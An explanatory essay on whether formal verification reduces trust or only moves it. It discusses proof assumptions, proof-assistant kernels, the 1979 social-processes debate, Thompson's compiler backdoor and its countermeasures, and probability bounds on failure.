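# Does Formal Verification Reduce Trust or Only Move It?

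## What does a proof about a system establish, and what does it assume?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what it should. Engineers specify in a formal language what the system should do, describe the system mathematically, and prove that the description meets the specification. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and dates the first supporting software to the early 1970s. Early proofs were on paper and dealt with simple programs, but engineers now verify compilers and operating-system kernels.

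A proof about software assumes many things, including that the formal statement captures what people wanted and that the processor adds correctly. This has led to a dispute about what verification achieves. The weaker claim is that something must always be trusted without proof. The stronger claim is that the remaining assumptions deserve as much doubt as the assumptions the proof removed, so verification only moves trust.

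### Testing and proof

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. One wrong output shows that the program is faulty, but right outputs show only that it works on the inputs tested, and most programs have too many inputs to test them all. A function of two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. A proof covers every input at once because its reasoning applies to an arbitrary input. In a quiz in Communications of the ACM, readers needed only one failing case to show that each of several versions of a small search program was faulty, but for the next version they had to give an argument that it was correct.

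The price of this generality is that the result is conditional. It has the form

$$(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow G$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". $G$ is the *guarantee*, the property that engineers want the proof to secure for the running system, and the $A$'s are the assumptions. If one of them is false, the implication still stands but gives no information about $G$. The program may be fine all the same. The newsletter Computer Things, in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), points out that people sometimes add an assumption only to make the proof easier, and then the code can work where the assumption fails.

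Only some of the assumptions (the $A$'s) appear in the theorem. The theorem is about mathematical objects, but the running system is physical. Applying the theorem to the system therefore requires further assumptions, such as that the compiler translates the code faithfully, and these may not appear in the theorem.

### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a value $v$ in a sorted array $t$ of $n$ cells. The program looks at the middle cell, discards the half that cannot contain $v$, and repeats. Its *specification*, the formal statement of what it should do, is short. Marché and Filliâtre, in *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, give one for a version in the programming language C. The caller must supply $n \geq 0$ and a genuine array of $n$ cells. The program must return a number $r$ with $-1 \leq r < n$, such that

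- if $r \geq 0$, then $t[r] = v$;
- if the array is sorted and $r = -1$, then $t[k] \neq v$ for every $k$ from $0$ to $n-1$.

The program keeps two indices, *low* and *high*, which start at the two ends of the array. On each pass it computes *mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounding down. If the cell at *mid* holds $v$, the search ends. If it holds something smaller, *low* becomes *mid* + 1; if it holds something larger, *high* becomes *mid* − 1.

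The proof relies on a fact that stays true throughout the loop: if $v$ is in the array, it lies between *low* and *high*. This holds at the start because the two indices span the whole array. On each pass *low* ≤ *high*, so *mid* lies between them. If the middle cell is smaller than $v$, so is every cell before it, because the array is sorted, and moving *low* past *mid* cannot exclude $v$. If the middle cell is larger, the same reasoning allows *high* to move below *mid*. The span shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end, either with $v$ found or with *low* above *high*, which means $v$ is not in the array.

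That argument is correct for mathematical integers, but Java's standard integers have 32 bits, so the largest is $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. If the program searches an array of 1.5 billion cells for a value in the upper half, then after one pass *low* is 750,000,000 and *high* is 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too big for 32 bits and wraps round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative index, and the program crashes.

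*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts that the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, tested it, and published it with this overflow error, which went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had made the same error in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. Computing the midpoint as *low* + (*high* − *low*) / 2 avoids the overflow. Bloch's first repair for C, however, relied on signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

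Bentley's proof was informal. Whether a machine would have caught the gap in it depends on the *model*, the mathematical description of a language, machine or environment that a proof uses in place of the real thing. A user on the mailing list of Frama-C, a toolset for analysing C programs, had verified a tutorial's binary search under an "exact" model of integers, in which overflow cannot occur. Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* shows the same dependence with Gobra, a verifier for the language Go. With overflow checks on, Gobra rejects the original midpoint line and accepts the repaired one. When the array length goes up to $2^{31}$, the repaired program passes at the tool's default integer width but fails when the user specifies 32 bits.

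Whether the original mistake counts as a wrong property or a broken assumption is partly a matter of taste, as Computer Things concedes, but both the property and the assumptions have to be right. Even with the midpoint line repaired and a machine-checked proof over 32-bit integers, the guarantee that the compiled program searches correctly still depends on all of the following.

| Assumption | What it means for binary search | Kind |
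|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal clauses express what callers want from a search | Added |
| Inputs | The caller passes a real array of $n$ cells, in sorted order | Inherited |
| Model of the language | The formal rules for integers, arrays and loops match the real language | Added |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source code does | Inherited |
| Processor, memory, operating system | Instructions work as documented, and no other program changes the array during the search | Inherited |
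| Proof checker | The checker accepts only genuine proofs | Added |
| Logic | The axioms and rules do not lead to false conclusions | Added |

An *inherited assumption* is one that users relied on before anyone verified the program, such as that the processor works. An *added assumption* comes in only with the verification, such as that the proof checker is correct.

The specification, which looks like the safest item here, leaves out two requirements. It doesn't require the array to stay unchanged, so a program could meet the clauses above by writing $v$ into the first cell and returning 0. It also sets no limit on running time, so a program that checked every cell in order would meet them too.

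### How a proof assistant works

A proof about software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for anyone to check by eye. People and AI systems therefore write such proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal proofs. Widely used proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

Proving a theorem with a proof assistant involves searching for a proof and checking it. The user states the theorem and gives instructions such as "use induction on $n$" or "simplify", and the assistant runs search procedures that try to fill in the steps. These procedures may be large and sophisticated, and they may have faults. The *kernel*, the small part of the assistant that decides whether a proof is accepted, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of the logic. In Rocq, the search procedures build the whole proof as one object, which the kernel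 then checks. In Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant, only the kernel can create a value of the type "theorem", so every theorem has to pass through it step by step. In both designs, a faulty search procedure can fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept an invalid one. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a search program or an AI system supplied the steps.

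HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for people to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Older provers did not separate a kernel from the rest of the program. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) reports J Moore's remark that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe the results of the prover NQTHM would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer.

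The arrangement is useful because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding a proof requires choosing a rule at each step. If ten rules apply at each of fifty steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences, but the checker has to go through only one.

A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap operations that sorts any input of a given length, and mathematicians want to know the shortest list for each length. Proving that a list is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. For nine inputs, where the answer is 25 operations, the first search used an ad hoc Prolog program. The slides *some thoughts on machine-assisted proofs* (2018) describe what it took to believe the answer, including a second method, whose logical encoding was itself wrong several times, and a rerun with a program that had been proved correct. Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson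 Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, used a different method for eleven inputs. A heavily optimised search found that 35 operations are necessary and wrote out a certificate, a record of how the bound follows. A separate program, which Harder had proved correct in Isabelle, then checked the certificate. A mistake in the search program would have produced a certificate that the checker rejects.

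Checking a proof can be slow. Some proof assistants allow a step of the form "run this computation and look at the result", and Ringer and colleagues note that one such step can take as long as all the others together. Pollack suggests recording the path that the original tool found, so that a second checker only has to follow it.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For binary search, that is everything in the table above.

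In the 1970s, designers of military computer systems wanted to put all the security-critical software in a "security kernel" inside the operating system. (This is different from the kernel of a proof assistant, though both put the critical code in a small program.) If they could prove the kernel secure, the system's security would not depend on the rest of the software. Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) explains why this failed in practice, using the example of a program that manages a printer queue. The program has to read everybody's files, so it runs at the highest security level. But the kernel forbids high-level programs to alter low-level files, because secrets could leak that way, so the program cannot delete low-level files after printing them. Designers solved this by exempting the program from the rule. Security then depended on the kernel and every exempt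 program, and Rushby argued that a proof had to cover the combination, called the "trusted computing base".

Ringer and colleagues credit Rushby with introducing the concept of a trusted computing base, but the term is older. Nibaldi (1979) had already defined it in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Nibaldi also advised designers to exclude anything that security did not strictly require, so that they could concentrate on what was left.

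In work on verified software, the term now covers correctness as well as security. Engineers also speak of the *verification boundary*, the line between code covered by a proof and code accepted without one. In Rust, for example, the compiler can establish that ordinary code is free of memory errors, provided that the blocks marked "unsafe" are also free of them. A programmer has to vouch for those blocks.

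### Pollack's two questions

Suppose someone shares a computer file and says it contains a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. Pollack splits the problem of what it would take to believe this into two questions.

A machine can check whether the statement is derivable in the formal system, but then we need a reason to believe the machine. Pollack advises running the proof through an *independent checker*, a separately written program that checks the same proofs, and choosing one short enough to read and understand. The checker also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. To test these, one can compile the checker with a different compiler, run it on a different machine, and see whether the answer changes. Pollack does not find it credible that independent platforms would agree on a wrong answer. A fault in the checker's own code is more worrying, because it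 is present on every platform. If such a fault lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement, it is called a *soundness bug*.

No machine can check whether a formal statement means what we think it means, because one side of the comparison is an idea in somebody's head. A person has to do this, but they only need to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and any assumptions left open. The checker has dealt with the thousands of intermediate results. Pollack also warns that the reader sees text on a screen while the checker works on an internal form of the same formula, a difference he thinks people often overlook. If the two do not correspond, the checker's verdict is about a different statement.

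The second question is fairly easy for Fermat's last theorem, because the formal statement is hardly longer than the ordinary one. It is harder for software, because the reader has to understand the specification and every model beneath it, down to the description of the hardware. Pollack finds a different sort of gap there, because whether a physical chip behaves as its formal description predicts has to be tested by experiment.

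A correctness proof for binary search over unbounded integers is valid, and a proof assistant will accept it. The proof establishes a theorem about whole numbers, so a reader would be wrong to take it as a theorem about Java's 32-bit integers.

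## Who says that verification only moves trust, and why?

A machine-checked proof of binary search settles whether the program's steps achieve what the specification asks for. It also brings in four added assumptions, about the specification, the model of the language, the proof checker and its logic. People who say that verification only moves trust start from this exchange. Set out in steps, their argument is:

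1. Every proof about a system has premises that it does not prove.
2. Proving one of those premises takes another proof, which has premises of its own.
3. So however many proofs engineers add, they still trust something without proof.
4. So verification has only moved trust.

The first three steps establish the *weak claim*, that after any verification people still trust something without proof. This is hard to dispute. A chain of proofs is finite, so unless it runs in a circle it must end in premises that nobody has proved. (Gödel's theorem adds that a consistent logic strong enough for this work cannot prove its own consistency.)

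Step 4 is the *strong claim*, that what people still trust deserves as much doubt as what the proof freed them from trusting. It does not follow from the first three steps, which show only that people must still trust something, however small. It also requires the premise that the doubt a proof removes always equals the doubt its new assumptions add.

Users rely on inherited assumptions, such as a working processor, whether or not the program is verified, so these drop out of the comparison. Before verification, users relied on the program being right, and now they rely on the four added assumptions instead. The strong claim holds only if those four, taken together, are as doubtful as the unverified program was, a comparison that probability theory can make exact. Because the premise includes the word "always", a single system whose added assumptions are less doubtful than the program was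 would refute it. Other systems may still come out worse. For example, a team that proves a well-tested program against a careless specification, and then stops testing, may well be worse off than before.

### Who verifies the verifier?

The regress argument was in print by November 1979, when Communications of the ACM published a letter from Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia, one of several under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Abramson considered Euclid, a programming language whose designers expected people to verify every program written in it. A Euclid verifier written in Euclid should therefore be verified too, and it could be run on itself. If the answer is "Verified", Abramson asked, why would anyone believe it? If the answer is "Not Verified", the verdict comes from a program that has just failed its own test. If the designers rule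 out running the verifier on itself, they need a second verifier to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on.

Abramson was writing in support of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), an attack on verification that the same magazine had published in May. Its three authors, replying to the letters, called his point "technically correct" but denied that it necessarily made verification meaningless. So the best-known critics of verification accepted the weak claim but did not think anything like the strong claim followed from it. Their own objection was about who would ever read the proofs.

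Abramson's letter raises a special case of Agrippa's trilemma, an old puzzle named after an ancient sceptic. Anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason. The chain of reasons either goes on forever, returns to a reason already given, or stops at one without support. Requiring a verifier for every verifier leads to an endless regress, a verifier used to verify itself is circular, and a verifier that everyone simply accepts is an unproved stopping point.

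Foundationalists answer that some beliefs, perhaps including very simple steps of logic, are acceptable stopping points because they need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists answer that beliefs support one another rather than forming a line, and that what counts is how well the whole collection fits together. This is more than circular reasoning if the beliefs are independent enough that they could have conflicted but don't.

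Proof checking uses both answers. A small kernel, such as HOL Light's, is a stopping point that people can read for themselves. Pollack's advice to use an independent checker relies on agreement between checkers that could have disagreed. Either approach can fail, since readers can miss a mistake in a short program and two checkers can make the same mistake.

The trilemma doesn't support the strong claim, however, because it applies to every belief. Someone who trusts an unverified program because it passed its tests also relies on the expected answers being right and on the testing software reporting the results correctly, and they can't prove those things without further premises either. If the trilemma showed that proof only moves trust, it would show the same about testing, code review and measuring a shelf with a tape. It therefore gives no reason to treat verified and unverified programs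 as equally trustworthy.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which the written proof is only one step. The discoverer first explains the proof to a colleague at a blackboard. If the proof holds up, it circulates as a draft, then goes to referees and then to readers, who restate it in their own terms. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem, use it in their own proofs and connect it with other fields. At each stage, somebody may notice that it is wrong.

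They argued that a proof that hasn't been through this process is weak evidence. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had good reason to look for a mistake in the other's, neither found one. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its result only after a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans.

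They went on to argue that program verifications get none of this attention because verifications are extremely long and dull. Nobody sketches one on a napkin or borrows an idea from one, so a reader must either accept it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or reject it. They concluded that verification was "bound to fail", meaning that it could not affect anyone's confidence in a program.

In their 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues also described what they called the Titanic effect, in which a proof could make matters worse. Designers who believe that a structure is provably right tend to remove the safeguards they had built in for fear of being wrong, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The paper's example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers had written that they made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because such errors should not occur in verified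 programs. The Titanic effect is the closest the paper comes to a reason for the strong claim, since it explains how the doubt that a proof removed might come back. But the effect doesn't arise if people keep the error handling after the proof.

The November letters included two long replies. W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, compared verifiers to compilers. Programmers once translated their programs into machine code by hand and objected to letting compilers do it, he wrote, but people now trust compilers and nobody reads their output. He hoped that people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist then at SRI International, wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that he did not believe in deciding this by "a general election". In a later note on *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credits the 1979 paper with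 some excellent observations. But he complains that it compared a sensible engineering approach without verification to a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts held, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that proof is a social activity but denied that this counts against formal checking. Following the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, they argued that a proof has always done two jobs. It is a message that explains to people why a statement is true, and a certificate that shows it is true. A proof assistant can take over the certificate and leave the explaining to people, so the complaint that verifications are unreadable applies only to the message.

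They also argued that the social process breaks down in mathematics itself once proofs become long. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, using a great deal of computation. After three years, the reviewers for the Annals of Mathematics said they believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales responded by starting a project to check the whole proof formally. Mathematicians cannot always wait for a shorter proof, because some short statements have only very long proofs.

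De Millo and colleagues also made predictions, which have held up badly. They wrote that no one would manage to verify a system large and flexible enough for real work, but engineers have since verified compilers and operating-system kernels. They also wrote that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". Bernstein (2025) quotes that sentence at the start of *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, a report on how long such deductions take. He wrote computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers, one of them 9,951 lines long. Each took him a few weeks, while the rest of the work on the four papers took about a year in total. For two more papers he estimates a few months each, mostly to build up background that the proof assistant lacked. These are one person's papers, and Bernstein warns against reading too much into them.

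De Millo and Lipton, the two surviving authors, still hold their position. The title of Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) quotes a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, who had described their paper that way when Lewis was choosing texts for an anthology. In 2021 De Millo and Lipton took part in an online debate, moderated by Lewis, about whether the paper's points had survived. According to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), it was hardly a debate, because all three agreed that the points had survived.

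Part of the 1979 argument survives, but it supports verification. People's confidence in a proof assistant comes from a social process much like the one in the paper. Many people use the program, some read its kernel, and those who find faults report them. Belief in a verified program therefore still depends on a community. But trust has moved from many separate proofs, each with few readers or none, to one checker with many readers, and the community's work on that checker counts for every proof it accepts.

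In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that someone who has read neither the proof nor the checker need not be accepting the result blindly. He distinguishes a *justification*, which consists of reasons a person could give for a belief, from an *entitlement*, which lets a person reasonably rely on a source without being able to argue that it is reliable. Most people rely on memory, or on what others tell them, in this second way. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept a claim that they understand and that is presented to them as true, unless they have a stronger reason not to, and he extends this to proofs by computer. He even allows the resulting knowledge to count as a priori, meaning that its support doesn't come from sense experience. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had argued in 1979 that relying on a computer for the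 four-colour theorem made belief in it partly empirical.

If Burge is right, a person can be entitled to rely on a proof checker without giving further reasons, and doing so is not an act of faith. They lose this entitlement when there is reason for doubt, such as a recently discovered soundness bug in the checker. They might also be equally entitled to rely on a careful programmer's word that a program works, so entitlement alone cannot show that a proof has left them better off.

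### Abstract programs and physical machines

The next well-known attack came from the philosopher Fetzer, who argued in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted 2001) that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when it runs. He held that the idea of verifying a program rests on an ambiguity. "Program" can mean an abstract set of instructions for an ideal machine, and logic can settle what that machine does because its definition determines its behavior. The word can also mean something that makes a physical computer behave in certain ways. What a physical computer will do depends on causes, which people can learn about only from experience and therefore with some uncertainty.

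The proof for binary search shows that *mid* always lies between *low* and *high*. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the memory cell that holds *mid*, the program may look in the wrong place or crash. The proof is still correct, because it applies to an ideal machine in which bits don't flip.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, remembers Fetzer's article as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should therefore stop paying for it. To refute the first claim, he takes a specification that is true whatever happens. One step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on real hardware, so verification is possible. This works against the claim as Ladkin words it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a guarantee, because a specification that every behaviour satisfies gives no information about what the machine will do. Fetzer's difficulty returns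 as soon as the specification excludes something. Fetzer denied having called the whole enterprise impossible, protesting in an online exchange that he had consistently held that program verification "can exist as a branch of applied mathematics".

In that sense, the field's founders had already stated his conclusion. In the 1969 paper that introduced his logic for reasoning about programs, Tony Hoare looked forward to proofs covering the program, the compiler and the hardware design. He wrote that only the reliability of the electronics would then limit people's confidence in the results.

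Fetzer's argument supports the weak claim well, because no proof can remove the step from the ideal machine to the physical one. It doesn't support the strong claim, because most of the doubt it raises exists whether or not anyone verifies the program. A cosmic ray, for example, is just as likely to hit the computer if the program is unverified. Verification does add one assumption, that the ideal machine in the proof matches the documented behaviour of the real one. People can be wrong about that, but they can test it by running the same instructions on both machines and comparing the results.

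### A compiler that hides its own tampering

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes an attack that no reading of source code would reveal. Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, targeted the Unix program that checks passwords when users log in. *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (0xjet, 2022) summarizes the first part of the attack, in which a malicious compiler detects that it is compiling the login program and alters it to accept either the user's real password or one that the attacker knows. The login program's source code stays clean, but with only this part in place, anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the code that makes the alteration.

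Thompson hid it there as well by using the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. This lets a compiler hold information that no longer appears in its source. His harmless example was \v, the code for the vertical tab character. The first time, a programmer has to write in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once that source has been compiled, the programmer can replace the 11 in it with \v itself, and the existing compiler will supply the number when it compiles the new version. From then on the 11 exists only in the compiled program.

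The attack, which *Reflections on Trusting Trust* sets out as its final stage, applies the same method to a malicious change:

1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One alters the login program whenever the compiler meets it. The other recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces again.
2. The attacker compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
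3. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

Recompiling the compiler from its clean source now produces another tampered compiler, because the tampered one does the compiling. Thompson's moral was, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." OSnews also quotes him as saying that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

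A proof about source code does not protect against a tampered compiler, because every line of the source is correct. Worse, the compiler could also alter the proof checker so that it accepts whatever the attacker wants. In the strong claim's terms, the tampered login program is an inherited problem, because users of an unverified login program face it too, while the tampered checker is a problem that verification adds.

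David A. Wheeler developed the first of two well-known replies, *diverse double-compiling*, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion, S is its source code, and compiling S with A should reproduce A. The test needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, will differ from A byte for byte, because T generates machine code in its own way. But if T is honest, B should behave as S prescribes, and so should A.
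2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are two versions of the same compiler and should produce the same output from the same input. A came from compiling S with A, and C from compiling S with B, so A and C should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alteration, C won't, and comparing them will show a difference. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under its stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

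The test depends on several assumptions. T may be faulty or even tampered with, as long as this doesn't affect the test, so an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to pass. Compiling the same source twice must produce the same bytes, which won't happen if, for example, the compiler inserts the date. The operating system and processor that run the test must not interfere with it. A match shows only that A corresponds to S. If S itself contains malicious code, both copies will too, so somebody still has to read S.

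The other reply is to build a compiler from scratch instead of relying on an existing one. Programmers begin with a seed, a program so small that a person can check every byte by hand. They use it to build a simple assembler, use that to build a slightly better tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler, with readable source code at every stage. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they could build their whole collection of packages from a seed of 357 bytes. This assumes that people have read the seed correctly and have also read the source code of every later stage. The build also runs on an existing computer, under an operating-system kernel that was not built from the seed.

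Wheeler's method is a coherentist answer to Thompson, since it looks for agreement between compilers with separate histories, and the 357-byte seed is a foundationalist one. Both still require trust in something, and a malicious processor could defeat either. The seed replaces trust in a large compiled program that hardly anyone could read with trust in a few hundred bytes and a quantity of source code that people can read. Users must still trust the kernel and processor, as they did before. This moves trust, and the new position is plainly better if somebody reads the code.

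### What a short list of assumptions is good for

In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified systems, argues that verification does more than move trust. He asks whether adding software to enforce security merely shifts trust from the original system to new code that may also be long and hard to get right. He concedes that some trust always remains, since "the buck always stops somewhere," but he thinks that proof leaves much less code for people to audit.

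A proof assistant can use the same checker for arguments about machine code, Java programs, network protocols and rules about who may read which file. A team that wrote a separate analysis tool for each of these would have to trust every tool. With a proof assistant, the team trusts one small checker and whatever that checker needs to run, and any work people put into examining the checker benefits all the projects.

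The other reason is that although each new proof adds premises, it can also remove old ones. For example, to prove that a program running on a processor is correct, engineers need a formal description of the processor's instructions. Instruction manuals are long and full of typing errors, so that description is a serious added assumption. If the engineers also prove that the processor's design implements the same description, the two proofs combine into a theorem about the whole system, of the form "when these bytes arrive, those bytes go out", in which the instructions don't appear. An important mistake in the description would have made the combined proof impossible to complete. So engineers no longer have to trust the description, although they do have to trust a model of what lies beneath the processor's design.

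People can write down and examine the assumptions that remain. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish theirs to show where a fault could still occur. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for an unverified program, because a mistake on any line might matter.

A short list of assumptions can still be hard to check. "The processor behaves as documented", for example, covers billions of transistors. An assumption that nobody thought to list is a more awkward problem. Chlipala cites Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018 that extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. A proof that models the machine without a clock relies on the unstated assumption that timing reveals nothing. Chlipala proposes adding time to the models, which addresses this assumption but depends on somebody having thought of timing first.

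His argument gives reasons to expect fewer faults, but no count of them. De Millo and colleagues had asked for that kind of evidence in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, their reply to the letters of 1979. If the claim is that an imperfect proof can still raise confidence in a program, they wrote, "then that claim must be justified!" They said they knew of no objective evidence that verification did as well as casual testing, only the word of the verifiers.

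## How can we tell whether trust has shrunk?

De Millo and colleagues wanted evidence that an imperfect proof can raise confidence in a program. Before anyone can collect it, they have to decide what to measure, because people who say that verification leaves "less to trust" may mean any of these:

- fewer lines of code to inspect;
- fewer assumptions;
- a lower probability that the system fails;
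- assumptions that are easier to check;
- assumptions that many systems share, so that one person's scrutiny helps everyone.

These measures can give different results, as they do for the proof that sorting eleven inputs takes at least 35 compare-and-swap operations. If Harder had asked readers to trust the search program that found the answer, they would have relied on four assumptions: the search algorithm, the program that implements it, a compiler, and a computer with its operating system. Harder instead had a verified program check a certificate, and lists five things readers still have to trust: the hardware and operating system, the Haskell compiler, the tool that translates Isabelle definitions into Haskell, Isabelle's proof checking, and the formal statement of the problem. Readers probably also have to trust more lines of code, since Isabelle and its translator replace a single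 search program.

By the other measures, readers are better off. The formal statement is the only item on the list that is specific to this problem, and it consists of six short definitions. Everything else is general-purpose software that other people also use and test. The check takes 34 minutes and 6 GiB of memory, while the search took nearly five hours and 178 GiB, so far more people can repeat the check. The check is also less likely to give a wrong answer, because the search ran many threads at once, and such programs often have bugs that nobody notices. Harder gave up a little of this assurance for speed, by changing the order in which the translated code evaluates some expressions and by substituting the compiler's own function for parallel work. Harder argues that neither change can produce a wrong answer, but has not checked the certificate without them.

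The number of assumptions is a poor measure because it depends on how people word them. For example, listing the hardware and the operating system separately would add one to each of the counts above. The number of lines is better, but a short statement can still be hard to check. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP*, a critical look at proofs about software security, that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about the seL4 kernel well enough to give two lectures on it. Users ultimately care whether the system will fail, and the other four measures matter mostly as reasons to expect that it won't.

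### Adding up the doubts

If the guarantee $G$ fails, at least one of the proof's assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ must be false. Writing $\neg$ for "not" and $\vee$ for "or",

$$P(\neg G) \;\leq\; P(\neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\neg A_i).$$

The second step uses the fact that the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Adding them up double-counts cases where two happen together.

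The bound holds whether or not the assumptions are independent, though the sum overstates the risk if one misunderstanding would make two of them false at once. The list of assumptions must be complete, including those that don't appear in the theorem, so a cautious assessor might add a term for any that nobody has thought of. A long list can make the bound useless, since a hundred assumptions with a doubt of 0.01 each add up to 1.

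To see what a proof changes, let $h$ be the total doubt about the inherited assumptions and $a$ the total doubt about the added ones. Let $c$ be the probability that the code is wrong, meaning that on a machine that works as documented it would still break the guarantee for some input. Then

$$\text{before the proof: } P(\neg G) \leq c + h \qquad\qquad \text{after the proof: } P(\neg G) \leq a + h.$$

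The proof improves the bound exactly when $a < c$, meaning the added assumptions are less doubtful than the code was. The inherited doubt $h$ is the same with or without the proof. Computer Things discusses the worry that people might trust a verified version of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, too much when it runs on unverified network devices. Those devices belong in $h$, so they don't affect the comparison.

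A smaller upper bound doesn't always mean a smaller risk, because the risk before the proof may have been well below $c + h$. But it was at least $c$, since wrong code breaks the guarantee by definition (leaving aside a hardware fault that happens to cancel a bug). So if $a + h < c$, the risk has fallen.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The probabilities in this table are made up. The probability for the specification includes doubt about the model of the language, and the one for the checker includes doubt about the logic.

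| | Unverified | Verified, careful specification | Verified, doubtful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code wrong | 0.30 | – | – |
| Specification wrong | – | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Checker wrong | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hardware or compiler wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum (upper bound) | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.311 |
| At least one wrong, if independent | 0.307 | 0.0308 | 0.3077 |

If the faults are independent, the chance that something is wrong with the unverified system is $1 - 0.70 \times 0.99 = 0.307$. With a careful specification, the proof reduces this to at most 0.031, about a tenth of its former value. That is far below the 0.30 for the code alone, so the risk has really fallen.

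The checker would have to be very bad to change this result. Even if doubt about the checker were a hundred times larger, the total would be 0.13, less than half of what it was before the proof. The specification matters much more. If doubt about the specification rises to 0.30, the gain vanishes, as it always would if the strong claim were true. For a system with numbers like these, the dispute is mostly about whether the specification is more trustworthy than the code.

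### When an assumption turns out to be false

A system may still work when one of the proof's assumptions is false and the theorem no longer applies. Harder's example is a compiler that mistranslates some programs, but none of those involved in the check. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) recalls that others found flaws in some of his formal specifications, but that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. The binary search specification that didn't require the array to stay unchanged is similar, because a programmer trying to write a search will leave the array alone anyway.

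A finer bound takes this into account by multiplying each doubt by the chance that the guarantee fails if that assumption is false:

$$P(\neg G) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\neg A_i)\, P(\neg G \mid \neg A_i).$$

In the last column of the table, if a wrong specification coincides with a bad program only one time in five, the specification term falls from 0.30 to 0.06 and the total from 0.311 to 0.071.

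Evidence from before the proof still counts. On working hardware, an unchanged program can break the guarantee only if the code is wrong *and* an added assumption is false, because otherwise the proof would have failed. If passing a proof doesn't make a program more likely to be wrong, the risk is at most $h + \min(a, c)$. So a proof against a worthless specification gains nothing, but does no harm by itself. Verification can leave people worse off only if something else changes, such as the program, how people use it, or how much they test it.

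### Possible perfection

In the table, 0.30 is the probability that the code contains any bug. The chance that it fails the next time it runs may be far smaller. Java's binary search had a bug for nine years, but almost every search worked. People who approve safety-critical systems usually want to know how often a system will fail, and a proof doesn't give them a failure rate.

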